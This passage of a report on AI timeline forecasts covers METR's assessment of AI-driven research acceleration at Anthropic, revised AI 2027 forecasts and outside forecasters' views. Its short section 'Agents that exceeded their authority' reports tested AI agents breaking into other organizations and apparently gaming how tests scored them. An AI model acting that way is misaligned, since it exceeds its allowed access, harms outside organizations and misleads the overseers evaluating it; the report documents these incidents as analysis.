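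Lifland and colleagues then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive. They define a SAR roughly as AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could use only one or the other.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
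| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model of a software-only explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a multiplier of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The research-taste method is a simplified version of the full model and assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. It gives two dates, one that allows for uncertainty about the inputs and one that doesn't. The labour-uplift method gives the latest date. Lifland and colleagues think that its exponential curve may be too cautious, but that the staff estimates behind the curve may be too optimistic.

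The fourth method estimates how much each point of capability adds to research speed. That amount has been growing, and the method extends the growth in a straight line. If staff estimates of past uplift are accurate, the result is December 2027. If AI made no real difference a year ago, the whole speed-up has happened since then, so the growth must have been steeper and the result is July. Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can sustain an explosion, which is the point in dispute.

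Most of the simple methods give dates in the second half of 2027, but several rely on overlapping evidence. At least three depend on Anthropic's figures or its employees' estimates, and these extrapolate the same recent burst of progress, measured in different units.

The AI Futures Model simulates many futures, each with different values for its uncertain inputs. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 4% of runs reach a multiplier of 1.7 by November 2026. The February 2027 date is the median SAR date among only the runs that match METR's estimate. In the typical one of these runs, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, and automation continues to speed up progress from there.

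Some outside evidence supports that level of research taste. Halstead had mentioned in August that, in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. But the filter treats 1.7 as known, when METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It also relies on the model's most extreme runs, which may have reached the right number for the wrong reasons if the model is wrong about how automation works.

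A forecaster who believed the 4% would also have changed their estimate less. Suppose, hypothetically, that METR's finding was ten times as likely if the true multiplier was at least 1.7 as if it was lower. The chance of a multiplier that high would then rise from 4% to 29%. That is a large increase, but 29% is still too low to treat 1.7 as established. Treating it as established requires believing either that METR's measurement is very reliable or that the 4% was never credible. Lifland and colleagues seem to lean towards the second view. They looked for the fault in their model and found several candidates, but reached no strong conclusion.

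They also ran the model with a second condition, a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026. This made SAR arrive later, because most runs that reach 1.7 in November grow even faster than the second condition implies.

After weighing all this, every author expected SAR to arrive in 2027. They put the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The authors hope a slowdown will prevent what they forecast, and they argue that SAR in 2027 would make a pause extremely urgent.

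The largest piece of evidence is one report about one company, and outsiders can't check it properly. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and complained that forecasters should have updated their forecasts months earlier, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal progress.

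### Nineteen months of revisions

An Automated Coder can arrive well before SAR, and SAR before TED-AI, so only dates for the same milestone are comparable. Dates in the table without a probability are medians or a model's central date.

| Revision | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland 2030 |
| April 2025 | AGI, roughly the same as TED-AI | Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031 |
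| December 2025 | Automated Coder | AI Futures Model May 2031 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | Kokotajlo end of 2030, Lifland January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly later than in August 2026 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | Kokotajlo 50% before 2029, Lifland about 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | All authors: likely in 2027 |
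| November 2026 | TED-AI | Authors' estimates range from 35% to 65% before 2028 |

Lifland's forecasts for TED-AI have swung the most. His median went from 2031 to 2033 and then to 2035 within eight months of publication. If he now gives it at least a 35% chance before 2028, his median is probably not much later than 2028, about seven years earlier than it was in January.

Good forecasts move in directions that nobody can predict, so the change of direction isn't a fault in itself. If forecasters always moved their dates later, we could predict the next revision and should apply it now. The size of the moves is more worrying. In 2025 the group moved its dates back largely because it corrected its model or changed its assumptions, without any comparable change in AI itself. This suggests that switching between reasonable models can shift the dates by several years, and a median of "January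 2030" is far more precise than the method allows.

The forecasters' ranges have held up better than their medians. In August, Kokotajlo and Halstead both gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027, and Lifland gave a 10% chance of one by June 2027. The range always included an early arrival, so anyone who had planned for the whole range would have less to change now than someone who had planned for 2030.

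The dates could also move later again. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can do, and that the gap between forecast and reality is growing. He relies on internal data from OpenAI and Google, while the November update relies mostly on Anthropic, so part of the disagreement may be about which company is typical.

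It should be clear before the end of 2027 whether the November forecasts are on track. If the multiplier was 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November, the extra speed due to AI rose from 20% to 70% in six months. If it grew by the same factor over the next six months, the multiplier would be about 3.5 by May 2027. If METR repeated its measurement then and still found something near 1.7, SAR in 2027 would look much less likely.

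## Is the world keeping pace with the scenario?

AI 2027 made dated predictions so that people could check them. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, were among the first to do so. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the scenario's account of 2025 with what happened. It estimates a pace for each numerical prediction, where 1 means the world moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, if the scenario had a score rising by 20 points in a year and it rose by 13, the pace would be 0.65.

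Overall progress was between 58% and 66% of the scenario's pace, depending on how the categories of prediction were combined, with roughly 65% as the summary figure. By July more data had come in, and the pace was about 75% in a preliminary analysis. Most predictions without numbers were on pace.

The overall figure combines predictions that are progressing at different paces. When Lifland and Kokotajlo counted every prediction equally, the mean pace was 75% and the median 84%. So half of the numerical predictions were fairly close to the scenario's pace or ahead of it, and a smaller group that was far behind pulled the mean down. They think this method is worse than combining whole categories.

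The scenario fits the takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, into 2027. If progress since April 2025 runs at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would last from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Before counting any help from AI, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it to take longer than the 65% figure implies, because they thought computing power for training and the number of researchers would grow more slowly.

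The scenario's accuracy for 2025 is weak evidence about an intelligence explosion, though, because its forecast for that year hardly depends on AI doing AI research. Finding out whether AI has begun to speed up its own development requires evidence from inside an AI company.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and their combined time equalled that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

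Anthropic showed METR its benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, headcounts, counts of code, and figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency. METR also interviewed about 15 staff on a wide but predefined list of topics that excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In the passages Zvi quotes, they say they wouldn't be surprised if it were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

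The main measurement behind this comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own capabilities index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in estimating the trend from the scores. METR's broader judgement, a range of 1.3 to 3, also allows for the possibility that the scores are misleading.

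Outsiders could not have made this measurement. The Indian Express reports that the acceleration involved unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise kept its old pace. According to Zvi, who had always doubted that argument, the internal models rule it out. Adding the latest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. (A system card is the technical document that a company publishes with a new model.)

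METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, partly because it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing amounts of computing power, so some other input would probably have to grow a great deal for overall progress to double in speed. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI still helped mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that work done entirely by AI would soon matter more.

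METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the software loop, and found no evidence that algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would seriously limit progress over the next 12 months. This could be the most important finding in the assessment, since economists who tried to measure the same thing from outside got opposite answers. But METR isn't confident in it, because it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis, so nobody else can check it.

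### From twice as fast to five months ahead

If progress runs at 1.9 times its old pace, the increase is 0.9. AI accounts for 80% of that, or 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Starting from METR's rounder figure of 2 gives 1.8. Lifland and colleagues use 1.7, the figure behind their November forecasts.

Both inputs are uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate of total acceleration falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The table shows how fast AI alone would make progress under different assumptions.

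| Total acceleration | AI causes 50% of it | AI causes 80% of it | AI causes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 (all companies' models) | 1.2 | 1.32 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 (Anthropic's models) | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.9 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 2 | 2.6 | 3 |

According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Several figures in the table are in that range or just above it, so a reader who distrusts the 1.9 figure could accept most of METR's reasoning and conclude that nothing very surprising has happened.

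Lifland and colleagues calculate that a multiplier of 1.7 puts the world five months ahead of AI 2027. A rough check also puts the world ahead, but by less. In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, twice as fast by January 2027 and three times as fast once Agent-2 arrives that month. Algorithms account for half of all progress, so the multipliers for total progress are 1.25, 1.5 and 2. The scenario therefore passes 1.7 in January 2027, two or three months after METR finished its work. The scenario gives multipliers for only a few dates, so slightly different estimates for the dates in between could explain the difference.

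On these figures, the world overtook the scenario only recently. Lifland and colleagues also tried a multiplier of 1.2 for May 2026, slightly below the 1.25 the scenario had reached by early that year.

A five-month lead is hard to reconcile with the authors' own grading, which put progress at 75% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the world in November 2026 would be where the scenario was in June 2026. With a five-month lead, it would be where the scenario is in April 2027, ten months further along.

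Both could be right if AI at a given level of ability helps research more than the authors expected. The 1.9 figure could also be too high. If the true acceleration were 1.4 and AI caused 80% of it, AI would be making progress 1.32 times as fast. The scenario passes that figure around mid-2026, so there would be no conflict.

### How solid is the doubling?

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other companies speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how much they depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

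Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and give competitors a roadmap. The argument is reasonable, particularly for anyone who fears an intelligence explosion, but it means readers have to take a very important claim on trust. Full publication might not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together.

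Estimates from the published part of the evidence depend heavily on the method of analysis, and METR's alternative analyses put the acceleration anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4 across all companies. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make part of the acceleration only a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so adding the rivals' models could hide a real acceleration. METR itself lists the unusually slow growth of Anthropic's scores between 2023 and 2025 as a reason it might be overestimating the acceleration.

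Reasoning models make the baseline harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that their scores rise roughly two to three times as fast as those of earlier models, after an initial jump. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, before companies released reasoning models, and ends when they were standard. Suppose half of the baseline period ran at the old speed and half at 2.5 times that speed. The baseline would then average 1.75 times the old speed, and a later period at 2.5 would look 1.4 times as fast as the baseline even if AI did no research. The initial jump would shrink this effect by making the baseline steeper. Still, the change in the type of model could explain part of the 1.9, which is one reason to take METR's warning about late 2025 seriously.

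The AECI also consists mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to check. Anthropic trains its models heavily on that kind of task, so their scores could rise much faster than their ability to judge which experiment is worth running. METR limited its main conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason.

METR's estimate may also be too low. Some growth rates had recently risen further, more automation could speed progress up again, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the practical effects of AI.

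Staff reports are weaker evidence than they appear. According to The Indian Express, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Under the formula in AI 2027's takeoff supplement, a 12-fold labour uplift would make software progress 4.5 times as fast and total progress 2.7 times as fast, well above the 1.7 that METR's figures imply. Timing might explain some of the gap, because the polls concern the newest model while the 1.9 is a full-year average. People probably also overestimate how much AI helps them.

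METR (2026) said much the same about an earlier survey in May, when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report and judged that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the wording and scale of the questions were poor, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the claim of a fourfold uplift literally. For that to be true, AI help would have to be as valuable to Anthropic as having all its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. The post calls this very unlikely.

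Experiments probably understate the uplift from AI, whereas surveys probably overstate it. METR's study of software developers probably gave too low a figure because people who didn't want to work without AI stayed out of it. METR (2026) had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. The true figure could be almost anywhere between the survey and experimental estimates.

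METR also studied only one company, Anthropic. This matters less for a comparison with AI 2027 than for a forecast about the whole industry, because the scenario also follows a single leading company. But if Anthropic is unusual, other companies might not be able to repeat its acceleration, or might already have passed it. METR's figure of 1.4 for all companies isn't enough to tell, because METR didn't have the same access to the others' unreleased models.

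### What Anthropic has reported about itself

Anthropic's statements have moved towards METR's conclusion over several months. In its August risk report, the company said AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were close to saturation, the point at which they can no longer measure further improvement.

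A private version of the report was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the company had exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR's review of the public report concluded that it "overall understates" the acceleration. The difference between "not yet twice" and "just under twice" is numerically small, but readers of the public version would have got a rather different impression.

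In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to Zvi. The same month, Anthropic published an automation index, which tracks how much of the company's AI research and development its models do. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February, though still under human supervision. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the index isn't an independent check.

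The 26% also can't explain the acceleration by itself. If that share of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Most of the speed-up would have to come from help with work that people still lead, which is what Anthropic's staff told METR.

Measures of code give higher figures. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as they had before AI agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. But in a note for METR, Kwa (2026) calculated that if each line is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all put the uplift per researcher above twofold. Others at METR disagree with him, and the assumption about quality is hard to accept when AI writes most of the code.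 Even if he is right, a twofold uplift makes total progress only 1.26 times as fast under the supplement's formula.

Anthropic's most dramatic figure comes from a test in which each new model has to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic's overall progress has sped up far less, which is unsurprising because making code run faster is one small part of research and the results are very easy to check. Tom's Hardware also notes that the company's figures are unaudited.

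These measurements now have consequences under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic crosses it when overall progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its IPO filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

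METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The index has a central estimate of 1.9 and an interval that extends well to either side of 2, so it can't show whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold set at 2. A company that waits until the result is clear will be well past the threshold by the time it acts.

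McCandlish did not dispute METR's main findings. He said many of them matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands relative to the threshold.

### Is the speed-up feeding on itself?

An intelligence explosion requires acceleration that sustains itself, so doubling the speed of AI research is not enough. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in July that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by about 9%, short of the roughly 15% needed for the acceleration to sustain itself. Over ten points, productivity would grow only 2.4-fold instead of the required fourfold or so. This feedback loop can still speed up research a good deal, but the acceleration fades unless companies keep adding staff or chips.

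METR's findings don't show which side of this line the loop is on. Lifland and colleagues infer that the gain per point must have risen recently, because otherwise AI could not have produced such a large acceleration so quickly. METR saw no strongly diminishing returns, so it thinks there is a significant risk of still faster acceleration. But it measured Anthropic's pace over one year, which is too short to show whether each step is now making the next one sufficiently easier.

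Naam doubts that benchmark results are good evidence about such steps. He looked at the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete inside the company with 80% success. Between June and October 2026, this length grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's time-horizon trend would predict. He attributes the gap to benchmark design. Designers need tasks that a computer can mark, so they choose clear-cut problems, while much real work has vague goals and untidy data. Naam adds that METR knows about this problem and has been working to improve its tests.

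His evidence is closer to actual research than the AECI is, but it covers only about four months and comes mostly from OpenAI. He used little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released comparable figures. His evidence therefore doesn't refute METR's result for Anthropic, though METR hasn't shown that the result would hold at OpenAI.

The two findings may also be compatible. A model could improve quickly at clear-cut tasks but slowly at long, messy ones, and still save researchers a lot of time because their projects contain many clear-cut tasks. AI would then be a very useful assistant, but its contribution would level off once people spent most of their time on the parts it can't do. For AI to automate the whole loop, the length of the messy tasks it can handle would also have to grow quickly. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing the same measurement as OpenAI for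 the months in which METR found the doubling.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

AI misbehavior has run ahead of AI 2027's timeline in one respect. In the scenario, testers discover in January 2027 that Agent-2 might be able to break into other servers if it tried, and the public hears about serious trouble only in October, from a whistleblower. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing did break into another company, Hugging Face, and METR found in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July. METR thought the OpenAI agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them, which is closer to Agent-3's habit of making its results look good than to Agent-4's plan to gain influence and avoid being shut down.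 An AI with Agent-4's goals would probably have avoided such an obvious attack.

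## How likely do other forecasters think an early explosion is?

The AI Futures Project's forecasters think AI will probably be able to take over AI research in 2027. Few outside forecasters think this is likely so soon. Their forecasts vary widely, partly because they answer different questions, and most predate METR's November report that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

### The forecasts

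The survey question closest to an intelligence explosion comes from METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The researchers recruited 8 people with experience of AI research or forecasting and 10 superforecasters, who have excellent records on other subjects. They asked for the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. With groups this small, a few different participants could have changed either number a lot.

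When both groups assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, their medians were 20.5% and 18%. So they seem to have disagreed more about whether AI would soon be able to automate research than about how automated research would affect the pace of progress.

Larger surveys cover when AI will reach some level of ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, company staff, policy experts and superforecasters. The research group AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, analysed 2,778 responses from autumn 2023, and the group ran another survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped.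 Almost everyone underestimated it*, highlights a forecast about mathematics from the later survey. By July 2026, about 1,900 people had predicted the date of the first general AI system on the forecasting website Metaculus, according to its list of questions on AGI.

Three individuals have also made forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave his in the summer of 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and later led safety work at the American government's main AI agency, gave his soon after METR's report, and Zvi (2026) quotes it in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The third forecast is Zvi's own.

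| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, in Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Science continues undisrupted |
| AI researchers, in Todd | December 2024 | AI solves a famous unsolved maths problem | Median about 2054 | – |
| Pilot study by METR | Published August 2025 | Threefold acceleration before 2029 | Experts 20%, superforecasters 8% | – |
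| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI on sale | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 | It arrives before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI on sale | 50% by 2047 | It arrives before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | – |
| Greenblatt, Dwarkesh Podcast | Summer 2026 | AI research fully automated | Median 2030 or 2031 | – |
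| Christiano, in Zvi | November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year | About one in three | No slowdown |
| Zvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% | – |

Only the last two forecasts came after METR's report, so the earlier forecasters should probably revise theirs upwards. To illustrate, if the past year's news were four times as likely in a world heading for a threefold acceleration as in one that wasn't, the superforecasters' 8% would rise to 26% and the experts' 20% to 50%.

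### Why the numbers look opposed

The Forecasting Research Institute's medians imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (25% of 80%). Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of something more powerful by late 2027. Much of this gap is real disagreement, but some comes from differing definitions.

To count as AGI under the Institute's definition, an AI has to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks. It also has to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and most of the panel has to agree that it qualifies. An AI that did all of one company's AI research could fail to meet this standard for years because it was mediocre at law, or because the company kept it secret, as OpenBrain does with Agent-4. The Metaculus question even requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model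 car, a skill irrelevant to AI research.

Forecasts can depend on how a question is worded, even when the ability it describes is nearly the same. Grace and colleagues obtained a date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for when all occupations would become fully automatable. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, so the 69-year difference mostly reflects how people answer such questions.

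Greenblatt's median date is 2030 or 2031 for the full automation of AI research and about 2033 for AI that beats people at any job, yet he expects the second milestone within about a year of the first. The medians are further apart than that because in some futures the second milestone takes much longer, which pushes its median back.

Forecasts about jobs also have to allow for the time employers take to adopt AI. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten started with a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, defined as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. After factoring in how slowly employers would adopt it, the commenter arrived at a 1 in 16 chance that AI would replace half of knowledge workers by 2030. A newspaper could report either number as the forecast for AGI.

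Another much-quoted number, a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, came from an error. Panellists had predicted what share of the panel would later judge progress to have been rapid, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented their answers as ordinary probabilities. If everyone expected 23% of the panel to call progress rapid, the chance that most of the panel would might be close to zero. The Institute corrected the report after readers complained.

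The condition that nobody slows AI down matters most for the highest forecasts. Christiano's one-in-three estimate covers a single year. If the chance stayed the same every year, the total chance by the end of 2029 would be about 72%, although he has not made that forecast. Someone who also gave a 40% chance to a slowdown long enough to prevent superintelligence by then would lower that total to 43%.

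Such a slowdown is plausible. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that America, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. But a company that can't release a model might still use it for research, so the restriction might not affect the software loop.

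### How good have these forecasters been?

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI ability would improve. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

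In a late 2025 survey, the median expert predicted that AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of the 15 problems, and that earlier models had collectively solved three of them already. The jump was therefore smaller than it looked, but GPT-5.2 still reached the median forecast for 2030 within weeks of the survey.

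AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd, who had thought AGI by 2030 quite likely, gave only a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027. OpenAI claimed a solution in September 2026, but mathematicians have not finished checking it and may need years.

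The forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that there hasn't been one. But AI companies' revenue grew faster than they expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

Famous people in the field, by contrast, have often predicted progress too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five of their predictions by September and counted four as misses. Geoffrey Hinton thought AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman expected agents to join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code. The site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its sample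 leans towards exaggeration. Some of the misses were also close. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's own merged code in May 2026. Todd's rule of thumb is that what AI company leaders promise within six months takes six to 18 months.

Christiano once had much longer timelines. In an earlier interview, *Paul Christiano*, Patel summarized them as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Christiano now says the most obvious mistake in his past predictions was expecting slower progress. His change of mind is some evidence for an early explosion, since he wasn't defending an old forecast. But he relies heavily on the same METR report as the AI Futures Project, so their forecasts aren't independent.

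Forecasters' record is a good reason to distrust late dates for specific abilities, but a much weaker reason to believe in superintelligence next year. An explosion takes more than rising benchmark scores, so forecasters who were too slow about benchmarks may not be too slow about an explosion. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed several groups of forecasters, found that all had moved to earlier dates, and judged none of them especially reliable.

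### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI will keep improving but argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that its effects will take decades, as electricity's did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Similarly, a better AI model has to be made into a useful product, and then organizations have to change how they work. Organizations change slowly, with good reason, in fields such as medicine where mistakes can kill people.

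They also argue that intelligence gives less power than people assume. Some outcomes depend so much on chance, or on information nobody has, that more intelligence soon stops improving forecasts. Power also depends on money, legal authority and control of equipment, and people who have those things can use AI too. On this view, even a very capable system remains a tool within existing institutions.

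Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that companies could adopt AGI faster than they adopted computers. He says computers spread slowly because companies needed new departments, specialists and software, whereas an AGI could do that work itself and even plan the training of human staff. He concedes that regulation is a very strong reason to expect a longer delay.

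Slow adoption in hospitals and banks wouldn't stop the software loop, because only the AI company has to adopt the technology, and it already has the chips and a strong incentive to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore strong against rapid change in the wider economy, and the lack of large effects on GDP so far supports it, but it is much weaker against an explosion in AI research. The participants in METR's pilot were divided along similar lines. Even assuming a threefold acceleration, superforecasters thought extreme effects on society were far less likely than the experts did.

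The argument about intelligence does apply inside the company. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Greenblatt, pointed out that many researchers were already trying to make language models reason in 2022 but didn't succeed until they had far more computing power, which suggests that cleverness wasn't the main shortage. Greenblatt thought researchers could probably have got interesting results even with GPT-3, but they lacked the detailed intuition to set up the training properly, and bugs slowed them down. He thought today's AI could already match mediocre researchers, but that such researchers aren't much use. The crucial test is whether AI can match the judgement of very good ones.

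### Reliability and broken promises

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the psychologist Gary Marcus objects to the AI 2027 forecast. He calls it inexcusable for forecasters to ignore earlier failed predictions, such as the 2012 claim that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017 and the 2023 claim that AI would stop making things up within months. He also thinks the scenario lacks any explanation of how its agents overcome their errors, or how companies would train them in fields where answers are hard to check.

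Marcus also argues that the scenario depends on a series of unlikely events. If it needs eight independent events, each with a 5% chance, its overall chance is about 1 in 26 billion. He chose 5% for illustration and called it generous. If each event had an 80% chance, the overall chance would be 17%.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes the whole story literally. But an explosion doesn't require China to steal Agent-2, models to think in neuralese, or AI to keep humanlike pets. The steps also aren't independent, because an AI that is good at research makes several of the later ones more likely. We still have to multiply the probabilities of the claims at the core of the short-timeline view, but there are only four, and none looks like a 5% chance any more.

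The history of broken promises is harder to dismiss. Driverless cars are the best comparison, because a system that worked most of the time was still unsafe to sell. Mistakes matter less in AI research, where a failed experiment wastes computing time and a company can throw away bad code if it notices in time. Greenblatt adds that progress in AI research is unusually easy to see. A researcher trying to train a model twice as fast can tell when they are halfway there, whereas someone working on a proof may not know how close they are to finishing. Improvements also tend to add up, so many modest ones can produce as much progress as a breakthrough.

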